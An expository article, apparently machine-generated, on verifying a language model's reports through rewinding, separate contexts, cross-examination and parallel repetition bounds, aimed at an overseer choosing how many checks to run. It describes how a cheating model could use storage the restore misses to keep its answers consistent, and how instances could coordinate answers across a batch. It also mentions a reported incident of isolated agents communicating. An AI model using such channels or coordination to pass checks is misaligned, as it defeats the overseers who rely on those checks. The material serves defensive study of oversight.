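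At every size, the verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 oracle queries, with a soundness error of less than one in a trillion. The number hardly changed because it depends on robustness, whose median stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. With 67 million views, the verifier made 840,000 times fewer queries than the full computation and took about an eighth of the time. With a few million views or fewer, running the computation directly would have been faster. That comparison is unfavorable to the protocol, though, because the classifier's answers came from a precomputed table. If each answer required a person or a large model, the verifier would save time at much smaller sizes. At the larger sizes, the prover did about 60 times as much work as the direct computation.

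The experiment shows what resources the protocol needs, but it gives an overseer little evidence about how a language model would behave, because the prover was a program that followed the protocol. The researchers also chose images whose computations had a robustness of at least 1/8 at the smallest size, so the experiment doesn't show that robustness is common. They acknowledge that a verifier could estimate a simple majority without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. The same is true of the 800 companies. The protocol becomes necessary when a computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose the next question.

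In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues tested rewinding against the cryptography it replaces. When a verifier cannot rewind the prover, the prover typically has to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each string so that it cannot change the string later. The researchers replaced the fingerprints in an existing system, Flock, with rewinding, and the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain came from weaker security settings, which were still adequate because a rewindable prover gets only one attempt per run, and the verifier sees it, while a prover that works offline can keep trying until it succeeds by chance.

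### Cross-examining copies of a debater

The idea of questioning a model from a saved state is older than RIPs. It came up in work on *debate*, a method in which two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested debates between people and found that the dishonest side could often use ambiguity to avoid being caught.

Suppose a debater claims that a group's revenue is 110, with 60 from one division and 50 from the other. The true total is 100, but the debater has counted a product line worth 10 in both divisions. If the opponent challenges either figure, the debater replies that the product line belongs to that division. Each figure looks correct on its own, so a judge who has time to check only one will not notice the double counting.

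The researchers' remedy was *cross-examination*. The opponent may question copies of the debater from before the challenge, and the copies cannot communicate. The opponent asks them which division the product line belongs to. If they consistently name the first, the opponent attacks the 50. If they contradict each other, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Either way, the debater has to settle on a complete account before knowing which part the opponent will attack, as a rewindable prover has to settle on a complete table. (Nobody can restore a person to a saved state, so one proposal for human debates was to go back and replay the debate whenever a debater's answer seemed to have shifted.)

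In theory, ordinary debate can settle problems in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems with exponentially long solutions. The debater has to commit to an entire solution, although the judge sees only small pieces of it.

Cross-examination still depends on an honest opponent who understands the argument well enough to ask the right question. In an RIP, the verifier chooses the questions itself and doesn't need an honest model, but Guan and colleagues' protocol covers only robust computations.

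### Storage that the restore misses

All of these guarantees require the verifier to restore everything the model can write to. Guan and colleagues state that soundness fails if a cheating prover has access to external storage that the verifier does not rewind.

Suppose the model that extracts the figures can save files. When the analyst asks for the total, it replies 110 and saves that number in a file. The analyst restores the model and asks for the first part. The model reads the file, replies 70 and adds that number to the file. After the next restore, it reads both numbers and replies 40. The three replies add up, so the model passes as if all the questions had been in one context. The other arrangements have the same weakness, since a shared file would let A read B's questions or connect forty fresh contexts.

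Information can also pass between questions in less obvious ways than through files. Some AI products have a memory feature that carries text from one conversation to the next, and some tools log the requests they receive. Even a read-only source may matter a little, since the model can use a clock to estimate how many questions came before. The analyst can also leak information by accident, for example by mentioning an earlier reply in a later question. Questioning the model without any tools is probably safest, because it needs only the filing and the question.

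One easy test is to ask the same question early and late from the same saved state. If the replies differ, either the restore was incomplete or small numerical differences in how the hardware runs the model changed the output. Identical replies are weaker evidence that the restore was complete, because a model with a hidden channel might not use it for every question.

Isolation can fail on a large scale. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated with one another in a July 2026 incident.

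### What separate contexts cost

The best measurements of token use come from a different use of language models, answering questionnaires. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) put 16 survey questions to models in three ways and counted the input tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Putting all 16 questions in one prompt took 723 tokens. Using a fresh context for each question took 4,288 in total. A running conversation that asked one question at a time took 8,216, because every new call included the whole conversation so far.

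Running times followed the same order, but in different proportions. The full survey of 7,530 simulated respondents, repeated three times with Llama-3.3-70B, took about 1 hour 35 minutes with batches, 3 hours 22 minutes with fresh contexts and 9 hours 29 minutes with running conversations. Fresh contexts used almost six times as many input tokens as batches but took only about twice as long. One likely reason is *prefix caching*, which the software uses automatically where it can. When several prompts begin with the same text, the computer processes that text once and reuses the result for each prompt.

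Prefix caching is close to the fourth arrangement. If a plain language model has no tools or memory, its state depends only on the text it has read. A fresh context that begins with the filing should therefore produce the same answers as a restored state, apart from random choices and numerical noise, and only the cost differs. An analyst who uses a model through a company's website usually cannot save its state, but can get the same independence by sending the filing in a fresh context with each question.

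Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, give a formula for the saving. In a simplified form, let $c$ be the length of the material that all $N$ questions share, and let $q_i$ be the length of everything that belongs to question $i$ alone. With separate contexts, and with $K$ batches, the numbers of input tokens are

$$T_{\text{separate}} = Nc + \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i, \qquad T_{\text{batched}} = Kc + \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i$$

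Batching saves tokens only on the shared material, so the saving depends on how much longer that material is than the questions. In one of the four surveys that Li and colleagues used, the shared material averaged 491 tokens and a question averaged 71, and each question also came with examples of the respondent's other answers. Across all their tests, batching cut the number of prompt tokens by 30 to 71 percent, with an average of 58 percent, and made the models 3.3 to 14 times faster. Without batching, predicting every answer in the World Values Survey would take about 25 million prompts and cost at least $11,126 with GPT-6 Astra or $58,552 with Claude Fable 5.

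A company filing is far longer than a survey respondent's profile, so the difference is larger. If the filing has 100,000 tokens and each of the forty questions has 70, forty fresh contexts take about 4 million input tokens, two batches take about 203,000, and a single context takes about 103,000. Restoring the model's saved state before each question also takes about 103,000, but the computer has to copy that state each time. Guan and colleagues assume in their analysis that this copying takes no resources, though they note that it does for a real model.

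Li and colleagues group related questions and put the easier ones first, so that the model can use its earlier answers in later ones. For instance, correctly predicting how important religion is to somebody may help the model predict that person's view of same-sex marriage. This makes sense for predicting opinions, because one person's opinions tend to be correlated. In a cross-check, the analyst has to avoid this, because agreement between answers is informative only if the model could not use one to produce the other.

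The table compares the four arrangements for the forty questions. It assumes a 100,000-token filing and, when A and B are apart, a check with $v = 0.9$.

| Arrangement | Input tokens | Best chance of a false report passing all twenty checks | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one context | 103,000 | 100% for a pure consistency check | The model can make its replies fit together |
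| A's questions in one context, B's in another | 203,000 | Between 12% and 90%, depending on the game | At least as much as one check |
| A fresh context for each question | 4,003,000 | 12% | As much as twenty independent checks |
| One saved state, restored before each question | 103,000, plus forty restores | 12% | The same, if the restore covers everything the model can write to |

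## How answers within a batch can be coordinated

Two instances that never see each other's questions can still pass a batch of twenty checks with probability above $v^{20}$. This is possible because each instance reads all twenty of its own questions before answering any, and the two can use this to make failures on different checks happen together.

Suppose two checks each have $v = 2/3$. Provers who give a false report fail each check at least a third of the time, even in a batch, but they may be able to influence *when* they fail. If the failures are independent, they pass both checks with probability $2/3 \times 2/3 = 4/9$. If they fail both checks on the same occasions, they pass both with probability $2/3$. Their chance of passing each check is the same in either case, but in the second case they never pass one check and fail the other.

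The strategies below are worst cases that theorists constructed to find out what two perfectly prepared provers could achieve. None comes from observing an AI model. They matter because a soundness error has to hold against every strategy, including ones that no current model uses. Only experiments can show how much a real model's answers depend on the rest of its batch.

### Feige's game

In 1991 the computer scientist Uriel Feige described a game in which playing a second copy adds no confidence. The verifier flips one coin for Alice and another for Bob, and shows each player only their own result, a 0 or a 1. Each player then names a player and a bit. They win if they both name the same player and state that player's true bit. For example, if Alice has a 1, they win if both say "Alice has 1".

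Alice and Bob can win half the time. Alice always states her own bit truthfully, Bob always says "Alice has 0", and they win whenever Alice has a 0.

They cannot do better, as *Feige's Noninteractive Agreement (NA) 2P1R game* proves in a few lines. To win at all, the player they name must sometimes state their own bit truthfully. Suppose that this player is Alice, and that she says "Alice has 0" when she gets a 0. (The other cases work the same way.) Now fix Bob's bit, which also fixes what he says:

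- If Bob says "Alice has 0", they lose when Alice has a 1, because his statement is false.
- If Bob says anything else, they lose when Alice has a 0, because the two statements differ.

Either way, they lose for at least one of Alice's two equally likely bits. This holds for both of Bob's bits, so the value is 1/2.

Now the verifier plays two copies at once. Alice gets two bits, Bob gets two bits, and each makes one statement about each copy. If they played the copies separately, they would win both with probability 1/4. Feige's strategy does twice as well. In copy 1 both players name Alice, and in copy 2 both name Bob. Alice states her *first* bit in both copies, and Bob states his *second* bit in both copies. The other two bits play no part, which leaves four equally likely cases:

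| Alice's first bit | Bob's second bit | Statements in copy 1 | Statements in copy 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both say "Alice has 0" | Both say "Bob has 0" | Win both |
| 0 | 1 | Alice says "Alice has 0", Bob says "Alice has 1" | Alice says "Bob has 0", Bob says "Bob has 1" | Lose both |
| 1 | 0 | Alice says "Alice has 1", Bob says "Alice has 0" | Alice says "Bob has 1", Bob says "Bob has 0" | Lose both |
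| 1 | 1 | Both say "Alice has 1" | Both say "Bob has 1" | Win both |

They win both copies exactly when Alice's first bit equals Bob's second, which happens half the time. So the value of two copies is still 1/2.

The strategy works because the players' guesses are either both right or both wrong. Someone has to guess in each copy, so Bob guesses Alice's bit in copy 1 and Alice guesses Bob's bit in copy 2. Each guess is right half the time, as in a single game, but both rest on the same assumption, that Alice's first bit equals Bob's second.

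Rao and Moharrami (2010), in *Lecture 10 + additional notes*, describe the same effect in terms of information. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the events of winning copy 1 and copy 2, then

$$\Pr[W_1 \wedge W_2] = \Pr[W_1] \cdot \Pr[W_2 \mid W_1] = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1$$

Whenever Alice and Bob win copy 1, Alice's first bit equals Bob's second, so she has stated his bit correctly even though they haven't communicated. She doesn't know whether they have won copy 1, but the verifier accepts only when the players win every copy, so the cases where they lose copy 1 don't matter.

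With more copies, the players can group them into pairs and use the same strategy on each pair. For an even number $n$ of copies, they win every copy with probability $2^{-n/2}$. Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Guess Your Neighbor's Input*, proved that no strategy does better. With twenty copies, the players win once in 1,024 attempts instead of once in about a million, so the batch gives as much confidence as ten independent checks.

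With three copies, playing two as a pair and the third separately would win all three with probability 1/4, but the best strategy does so with probability 5/16. It wins the first two copies less often than Feige's strategy does (5/16 of the time instead of half), but whenever it wins those two, it also wins the third. Schmidt and colleagues confirmed by computer that no strategy does better.

### Yes-or-no answers that fail together

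Feige's rule lets the players choose whose bit to talk about, but the trouble also arises without that choice, in an older counterexample by Lance Fortnow. Holenstein gives a version in which every question and every answer is a single bit, and $v = 2/3$, as in the example of the false total.

The verifier sends Alice and Bob the bits (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0), each with probability 1/3. Each player answers with a bit. The players win if exactly one of them has a 1 as a question or an answer.

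If both players always answer 0, they lose only on (0, 0), when neither flag is up. To win on (0, 0), one of them would have to answer 1 to the question 0. But then both flags are up, and they lose, whenever the other player's question is 1, which also happens a third of the time. So the value is 2/3.

With two copies, each player answers each copy with their question from the other copy. A player's flag is then up in both copies if either of their questions was a 1, and down in both otherwise, so the players win both copies or lose both. They lose on three of the nine equally likely combinations of questions: the one in which all four questions are 0, and the two in which Alice gets a 1 in one copy and Bob gets a 1 in the other. They win both copies with probability 6/9, so the value is 2/3 again, whereas separate play would give 4/9.

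Coordination doesn't help in every game, though. Suppose the analyst checks twenty false totals, each with reliable records of its two parts, as in the example with 110, 60 and 40. The records leave B only one usable reply to each question. A can vary its answers with the rest of its batch, but nothing in the batch helps it predict which figure the analyst will ask B about. A therefore fails each check with probability at least 1/3, whatever happens in the others, so its best chance of passing all twenty is $(2/3)^{20}$, the same as with fresh instances.

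The analyst loses this protection when most figures have no reliable record. The earlier bound $v \le 1 - \varepsilon/3$ relied on B having a single number for each figure. In a batch, B can give one number for a company's revenue when the analyst also asks about inventory, and another when the analyst asks about debt instead. B can therefore have a different table for every possible batch, and A can do the same with its sums. The bound still holds for each check on its own, but it doesn't show how often the failures coincide.

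### What longer answers make possible

In copy 1 of Feige's game, Bob makes a statement about Alice's first bit, but the value he gives is his own second question. He has put information about one check into his answer to another. The amount of information he can include this way depends on how many different answers the game permits. *Answer length* measures this as the number of bits needed to write down any permitted answer. A yes-or-no answer takes one bit, a ten-digit figure takes about 33, and a free-text reply of fifty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 830.

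A larger set of possible answers lets each player make a reply depend on more of what it saw in the other questions. If the rule compares the two players' replies, passing one check can mean that their guesses about many other questions were right too, so the chance of also passing several more checks may be only slightly lower. The number of possible answers also appears in the proof that Rao and Moharrami present of an upper bound on the value of a batch, where it limits how much the answers to some checks can reveal about the questions in the rest.

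Feige and Verbitsky (2002), in *Error Reduction by Parallel Repetition*, showed that this dependence on answer length is real and not just a weakness of the proofs. Let $s$ be the number of possible answers. As Holenstein summarizes the result, for infinitely many values of $s$ there is a game whose value starts at no more than 3/4 and is still at least 1/8 after a number of repetitions that grows like

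$$\frac{\log s}{\log \log s}$$

Eight independent checks would always be enough to get from 3/4 to below 1/8, because $(3/4)^8$ is about 0.10. When the checks are batched, any number an overseer fixes in advance fails for some game with long enough answers.

The result gives the rate of growth only up to a constant factor. If that factor were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, there would be games with 830-bit answers in which the provers still had a one in eight chance of passing all 86 batched checks, compared with less than one in ten billion if the checks were independent.

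These games are special constructions, and many games with long answers are probably harmless. But an overseer who accepts free-text replies cannot infer much from the number of checks alone. Only the part of the reply that the pass rule takes into account matters. If a program extracts one figure and ignores the rest, a page of explanation is no worse than the figure alone. If a second model reads two explanations and judges whether they agree, any wording that might change its verdict adds to the set of possible answers.

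Fortnow's game has already shown that short answers don't remove the problem entirely. Raz's *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition* gives another example with one-bit answers. Its value is close to 1, as it can be in a large set of accounts. The provers claim to have colored an odd number $m$ of points on a ring with two colors so that neighbors always differ. This is impossible, because at least one pair of neighbors must share a color. Half the time the verifier asks both provers about the same point and requires the same color. Otherwise it asks them about neighboring points and requires different colors. The provers' best strategy leaves only one pair of neighbors with the same color, and the verifier asks about that pair with probability $1/(2m)$.

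If the provers play $n$ copies separately, their chance of failing somewhere is about $n/(2m)$ while that number is small. Raz's strategy coordinates the copies as follows:

1. In each copy, a prover knows its own point and knows that its partner's point is the same or next to it. Both therefore prefer to put the clash on the far side of the ring, where the verifier isn't looking.
2. They use shared randomness to choose the positions of all $n$ clashes together. Each prover favors positions far from its own points.
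3. If they choose the same positions and no clash touches the points in question, they pass every check.

The two provers' preferences differ slightly because their points differ slightly. The chance that this leads them to different positions grows only like $\sqrt{n}/m$, where $n$ is the number of checks. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore roughly doubles the chance of catching the provers, whereas independent checks would nearly quadruple that chance.

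### Identical instances with no assigned roles

In all of these games, the two players know which of them is Alice. An overseer might instead send batches to two identical instances of one model, with the same instructions and no labels, so that an instance's replies depend only on the questions in its batch. With a single check, this restricts the instances because both have to follow the same plan. In a batch, the restriction can disappear, and adding checks can then make a false report more likely to pass.

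Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız discovered this effect in *On Parallel Repetition of PCPs* (2023). Their smallest example has three bits and a verifier that checks whether two of them differ. In accounting terms, suppose a report claims that, of any two of a company's three divisions, one made a profit and the other a loss, which is impossible. The analyst picks two divisions at random and asks one instance about the one listed earlier in the filing and the other instance about the later one. The check passes if one instance answers "profit" and the other "loss".

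Both instances follow the same plan, which assigns one answer to each division. With three divisions and two possible answers, at least two divisions must get the same answer. The analyst picks those two a third of the time, so the check passes with probability at most 2/3.

Now suppose the report makes this claim about many companies, and the analyst splits the questions about them into two batches. One instance gets the questions about the earlier division in every pair, and the other gets those about the later one. Both follow this rule: if any question in the batch is about a first division, answer "profit" to every question, and otherwise answer "loss" to every question.

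The instance with the later divisions never gets a first division, so it always answers "loss". The other instance answers "profit" unless its whole batch consists of second divisions, which happens only if the analyst picked the second and third divisions of every company. With $n$ companies, the false report passes with probability

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^n$$

This is 2/3 for one company, 8/9 for two and 26/27 for three. With twenty, the report fails about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

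The probability rises because a larger batch helps an instance work out which side it is on. A single question about a second division could go to either instance, but a batch that includes a question about a first division can only be the earlier batch. Once each instance knows its side, one can answer "profit" and the other "loss" without knowing anything about the companies.

The same thing can happen with less artificial checks. Four countries that all border one another cannot be colored with three colors so that all neighbors differ. If the verifier picks one of the six borders and asks two identical instances for the colors on either side, a false claim to have such a coloring passes with probability at most 5/6. Chiesa and colleagues show that the false claim passes with probability 35/36 when two of these checks are in a batch.

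The analyst could try to hide the sides by deciding at random, separately for each company, which instance gets the earlier division. This helps, but not enough. Each instance can base all its answers on its question about the last company on the list, answering "loss" to everything if that question concerns a third division and "profit" to everything otherwise. Two thirds of the time, exactly one instance gets a third division for that company, and then every check passes. The batch therefore passes with probability 2/3, however many checks it contains. A further result by Chiesa and colleagues implies that the instances cannot do better, but the checks after the first still add nothing.

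The test for this weakness is the value of a single check when each instance knows its role and may follow its own plan. Chiesa and colleagues prove that batching drives the chance of passing toward zero if and only if this value is below 1. In the three-divisions example it equals 1, because one instance can always say "profit" and the other always "loss". The earlier accounting check doesn't have this problem, because A and B have distinct roles from the start and $v$ already allows for them.

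The analyst can repair the check on divisions by asking both instances about the *same* division half the time and requiring the same answer. If one instance always says "profit" and the other always says "loss", they then fail half of the checks. With the sides chosen at random, the repaired check is Raz's ring with three points, whose value is 5/6 even when both instances know their roles.

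## How much confidence a batch guarantees

If answers are coordinated, a batch can provide less confidence than its number of checks suggests, but the theory of repeated games shows that this loss is limited. The limit depends on what the analyst compares the answers with. If the analyst compares them with figures already known to be right, the model gains nothing by coordinating. If the analyst compares the answers of two instances, the loss is still limited, but reaching a given level of confidence may take many more checks.

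All the examples use the same numbers. A false report passes a single check with probability at most $v = 0.9$, and the analyst wants it to pass the whole batch with probability at most 1 percent. Each figure takes ten bits to write down, so it can have 1,024 different values.

### Known answers keep their full weight

Suppose the analyst draws an entry of the report at random, asks the model for that figure, and passes the reply only if it matches both the report and the filing. If 10 percent of the entries are wrong, then $v = 0.9$, because no reply can match both documents when they give different numbers. Without the comparison with the report, the model could pass by correcting its mistake when asked. The other questions in the batch don't change this limit, so $n$ questions all pass with probability at most $0.9^n$, even in a single context. With 44 questions, that is 0.97 percent.

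The same rule holds when the analyst keeps part of the check secret. The model might have to give a total and its two parts, for instance, while the analyst looks up only one of the three figures. Let $X$ be the question, let $R$ be the analyst's secret choice, and let $Q(x, r, a)$ be the rule for passing. Write $p(x)$ for the chance that the best possible answer to $x$ passes. The value $v$ is then the average of $p(X)$ over the questions. The proof is short:

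1. Fix the whole list of questions, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, and any random numbers the model uses. This also fixes the model's answers, $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, although each of them may depend on the entire list.
2. Only the secret choices are still random. The analyst made them independently, so

$$\Pr[\text{all pass} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\big[Q(x_i, R_i, a_i) \mid x_i\big] \le \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)$$

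3. The questions are independent too, so the average of the last product is $v^n$.

Oded Goldreich (2023), in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems*, proves the rule for conversations of any length between a verifier and one prover. He draws the possible conversations as a tree and works backward from the end. Wherever the prover has to reply, it picks the best reply for each copy of the conversation, and the largest product of separately chosen factors is the product of the largest factors. The proof also covers batches that mix different checks. If ten checks have a value of 0.9 and ten have a value of 0.8, a false report passes all twenty with probability at most $0.9^{10} \times 0.8^{10}$, or about 3.7 percent. (The rule can fail for checks that rely on the prover's limited computing power, as Haitner explains in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*.)

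The analyst has to draw the questions independently. Suppose all the mistakes are in one tenth of the companies. If the analyst picks one company at random and asks 44 questions about it, the report still passes 90 percent of the time.

### What Raz's theorem guarantees for two instances

This proof doesn't work for the check with A and B, because the results of the different checks are no longer independent. Once A's questions are fixed, whether A's answers pass depends on B's replies, and each reply may depend on B's whole batch.

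In 1998, Raz proved that the chance of passing still falls exponentially with the number of checks, for every two-prover game with a value below 1. Raz, in *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games*, states the bound as

$$(1 - \varepsilon^c)^{\Omega(n/s)}$$

where $\varepsilon = 1 - v$, $s$ is the answer length, and $\Omega$ stands for an unspecified constant factor. The original proof gave $c = 32$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that makes $\varepsilon^c$ equal to $10^{-32}$, so the theorem showed that the decay was exponential but said little about how many checks an overseer would need.

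Holenstein simplified the proof, reduced $c$ to 3 and worked out the constants:

$$v(G^n) \le \left(1 - \frac{(1-v)^3}{6000}\right)^{n/\log(|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{B}|)}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{B}|$ are the numbers of different answers that A and B can give, and the logarithm is to base 2. In the accounts example, A gives three figures (30 bits) and B gives one (10 bits), so the exponent is $n/40$. The fraction in the formula is $0.001/6000$, or about one in 6 million. Getting below 1 percent requires $n/40 \approx 27.6$ million, so it takes about 1.1 billion checks.

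If the answers were independent, 44 checks would be enough. In *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition*, Suruga (2026) still calls Holenstein's bound the best known for general games.

### Why the chance of passing keeps falling

Braverman and Garg (2014), in *Small value parallel repetition for general games*, explain that all proofs of parallel repetition theorems use the same strategy, which is to show that if two provers could pass a large batch too often, they could also pass a single check more often than its value allows.

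Suppose A and B have a plan for the batch and have already passed some of the checks. In Feige's game, passing one check guaranteed passing the next. Holenstein's proof shows that this cannot happen for most checks in a large batch. Passing the earlier checks makes some lists of questions more likely than others, but the effect has to spread over all the remaining questions. If the provers pass the earlier checks with probability $p$, and $d_j$ measures how much this knowledge changes the probabilities of the $j$-th question, then

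$$\sum_j d_j^2 \le \log \frac{1}{p}$$

With $p = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about 6.6. Spread over 6,600 remaining questions, this allows a typical change of only about 3 percentage points.

Now suppose that after passing the earlier checks, A and B would pass a typical further check 97 percent of the time. They could use this to cheat when the analyst runs only one check:

1. A and B agree in advance to treat their real questions as the $j$-th pair in an imaginary batch.
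2. They use shared randomness to make up the rest of the batch, so that it looks like one in which they have passed the earlier checks.
3. They follow their plan for the batch, and each gives the analyst only the $j$-th answer.

No strategy passes a single check more than 90 percent of the time. If the imitation were good enough, the AI systems would pass one almost 97 percent of the time, so the typical further check cannot be that easy.

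Step 2 is the difficult one, because A doesn't know B's real question and B doesn't know A's. In Holenstein's solution, the provers jointly make up both questions and both answers for every earlier check they are supposed to have passed. For each other imaginary check, they jointly make up only one of the two questions, and a shared coin toss decides whether it is A's or B's. The condition that they passed the earlier checks links A's questions to B's. Once both provers know the answers to those checks, the link disappears and each can fill in its own missing questions privately.

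This is where answer length matters. Let $m$ be the number of checks already passed and $p$ the probability of passing them all. Holenstein proves that at least one of the others then passes with probability at most

$$v + 15\sqrt{\frac{m \log(|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{B}|) + \log(1/p)}{n - m}}$$

The second term is the imitation error, which grows with the amount of information the provers have to agree on. That amount can be 40 bits for every check already passed.

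The proof applies this result repeatedly, as long as the result guarantees that the next check passes with probability at most 0.95. In the accounts example, this works for only about one check in 12 million. A batch of 1.1 billion contains about 90 such checks, and $0.95^{90}$ is about 1 percent. The other checks only keep the error term small.

The figure of 1.1 billion probably reflects the limits of the proof more than what two provers could do. Holenstein did not try to optimize the constant 6000 and did not know whether the exponent 3 could be smaller. Braverman and Garg point out that the worst known examples require an exponent of only 2. A refinement by Holenstein also replaces the 40 bits with 10 in this case, because only the one figure they share links A's answer to B's, but that still leaves about 276 million checks.

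### Why answer length drops out for the accounts check

A bound that holds for all games has to depend on answer length, as Feige and Verbitsky's games show. But the accounts check is a projection game. Once A has given its three figures, at most one reply from B can pass, because B has to repeat A's value for the figure it was asked about.

Rao (2010), in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*, proved that the value of $n$ copies of a projection game is at most

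$$(1 - \varepsilon/2)^{\alpha \varepsilon n}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that is the same for every such game. The answer length does not appear, and the dependence on $\varepsilon$ is better than in Holenstein's bound.

Rao starts from the same imitation but counts the answers more carefully. Once the two provers have settled everything they share except their answers in the passed checks, those answers are independent given the shared information. They will seldom match unless the provers concentrate on a few answers. For example, if B spread its replies evenly over all 1,024 values, A would match it only once in 1,024 attempts.

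In general, suppose the answers match on all the passed checks with probability $\gamma$. Call a list of B's replies "heavy" if B gives it with probability at least $\gamma/100$. There are at most $100/\gamma$ heavy lists, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. All the other lists together contribute less than $\gamma/100$ to the chance of a match. With $\gamma = 0.01$, there are at most 10,000 heavy lists, and 14 bits are enough to tell them apart. Holenstein's count uses 40 bits for each of about 90 passed checks, or 3,600 bits in total. Longer answers increase that count but don't change the limit on the number of heavy lists.

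Rao does not give a value for $\alpha$, so an overseer cannot calculate a number of checks from this theorem. Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, found an explicit bound for projection games by a different method:

$$v(G^n) \le \left(\frac{2\sqrt{v}}{1+v}\right)^{n/2}$$

Dinur and Steurer's method removes B from the check. Since A's answer determines B's, the analyst could instead draw a figure, draw two sums that contain it, and ask two instances about one sum each, with both following A's plan. They pass if both sums add up and the two instances give the same value for the shared figure. Dinur and Steurer show that $v^2 \le c \le v$, where $c$ is the best chance of passing this comparison, so a bound on $c$ also gives a bound on $v$.

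The comparison behaves better than the original check when the analyst repeats it. Each copy of the check added to the batch multiplies the best chance of passing the whole batch's comparison by at most $2\sqrt{c}/(1+c)$. This factor is at most $2\sqrt{v}/(1+v)$, so with $n$ copies the best chance is at most $\left(2\sqrt{v}/(1+v)\right)^n$. The square of the original batch's value is no larger than that chance, which is why the exponent in the theorem is $n/2$.

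For $v = 0.9$, the factor is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{0.9}}{1.9} \approx 0.998614$$

Getting below 1 percent takes $n/2 \ge 3{,}320.3$, or 6,641 checks. Dinur and Steurer also give a simpler but slightly weaker formula, $(1 - \varepsilon^2/16)^n$, which requires 7,366 checks.

### Between 44 checks and 6,641

The table shows how many checks bring the chance of passing down to 1 percent for three values of a single check. The row for Holenstein's bound assumes answers of 40 bits in total.

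| What the analyst can rely on | $v = 2/3$ | $v = 0.9$ | $v = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers, or two instances whose answers are independent | 12 | 44 | 459 |
| Two instances, projection game (Dinur and Steurer) | 452 | 6,641 | about 729,000 |
| Two instances, any game (Holenstein) | about 30 million | about 1.1 billion | about 1.1 trillion |

The two lower rows are guarantees against every possible strategy. If $v$ is exactly 0.9, the true requirement for the accounts check is between 44 and 6,641. It cannot be below 44, because the provers can always treat each check separately.

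Feige's game gives some idea of how much the upper figure may overstate the number of copies needed. It is a projection game with a value of 1/2, so if the copies were independent, seven would bring the chance of winning them all below 1 percent. Dinur and Steurer's formula guarantees this only with 157 copies, but the exact result of Schmidt and colleagues shows that 14 are enough. The number needed for this game is therefore much closer to 7 than to 157, though one game is little evidence about others.

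The theorem doesn't help with small batches. For twenty checks, its formula gives 98.6 percent, which is worse than the 90 percent that already follows from a single check, so an analyst relying on the formula gets no stronger guarantee from twenty checks than from one. The result doesn't fall below 90 percent until the batch has 152 checks.

It would be convenient to assume that projection games lose only a small constant factor compared with independent checks. Raz showed that this is false, with the ring of $m$ points that two provers claim to have colored correctly. That check is a projection game, and its value, $1 - 1/(2m)$, is exactly 0.9 for a ring of five points. In batches of more than about $m^2$ checks, the provers can divide the batch into blocks of roughly that size and use the coordinated strategy on each block. They then pass with probability at least

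$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{4m^2}\right)^{O(n)}$$

where $O$ again stands for an unspecified constant factor. The number of checks needed therefore grows like $m^2$ as the ring gets larger, whereas independent checks would need a number that grows only like $m$. The table shows the same pattern in Dinur and Steurer's bound. When $\varepsilon$ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the number of independent checks rises about tenfold and the number of batched checks about 110-fold. Because Raz's constant is unspecified, his result does not show how many checks a ring of five points requires.

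Dinur and Steurer also show that for batches much smaller than $1/\varepsilon^2$ (100 here), the chance of catching a false report grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, which matches Raz's strategy. If the constant of proportionality were 1, a batch of twenty checks would catch a false report about 45 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for independent checks. The 45 percent figure is too uncertain to rely on, but it seems a more sensible rough guess than 10 or 88 percent.

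### What improves the guarantee

The most effective change is to make each check stronger. Reducing the value from 0.9 to 2/3 cuts the number of independent checks needed from 44 to 12. It cuts the number of batched checks proved to be enough even more sharply, from 6,641 to 452. One way to strengthen a check is to look up a few figures that enter many sums.

How the sums overlap also matters. A random walk through a company's accounts goes from a sum to one of its figures, then to another sum that contains that figure, and so on. If a few such steps are enough to reach almost any sum with nearly the right probability, the check is what Dinur and Steurer call an *expanding* game. They prove that for expanding games, the number of checks needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, as it does with independent checks, although the constant is larger when the steps mix the sums more slowly.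 Raz's ring is a bad case because it takes many steps to get from one side to the other. Accounts may be a bad case too if each division's figures connect to the rest only through one group total. The analyst can use the list of sums to compute how quickly the steps mix them, without asking the model anything.

If the analyst can wait, sending A and B one pair of questions at a time is much simpler, and 44 checks are then enough again. The batch theorems are mainly useful when the analyst has to send all the questions at once, or has only the results of a batch that somebody else ran.

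### Leaks and additional instances

The guarantees assume that nothing passes between A and B, but a small leak weakens them only by a limited amount. Suruga describes the standard argument. Two provers who exchange at most $c$ bits could instead guess those bits from shared randomness, and they would guess correctly with probability at least $2^{-c}$. The leak can therefore raise their chance of passing by a factor of at most $2^c$.

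For a leak of ten bits, enough to pass on one figure, the factor is 1,024. With Dinur and Steurer's bound, the analyst can offset this with 16,636 checks instead of 6,641, or about 1,000 more for each leaked bit. A shared file of whole answers would leak thousands of bits, too many for the analyst to realistically offset with more checks.

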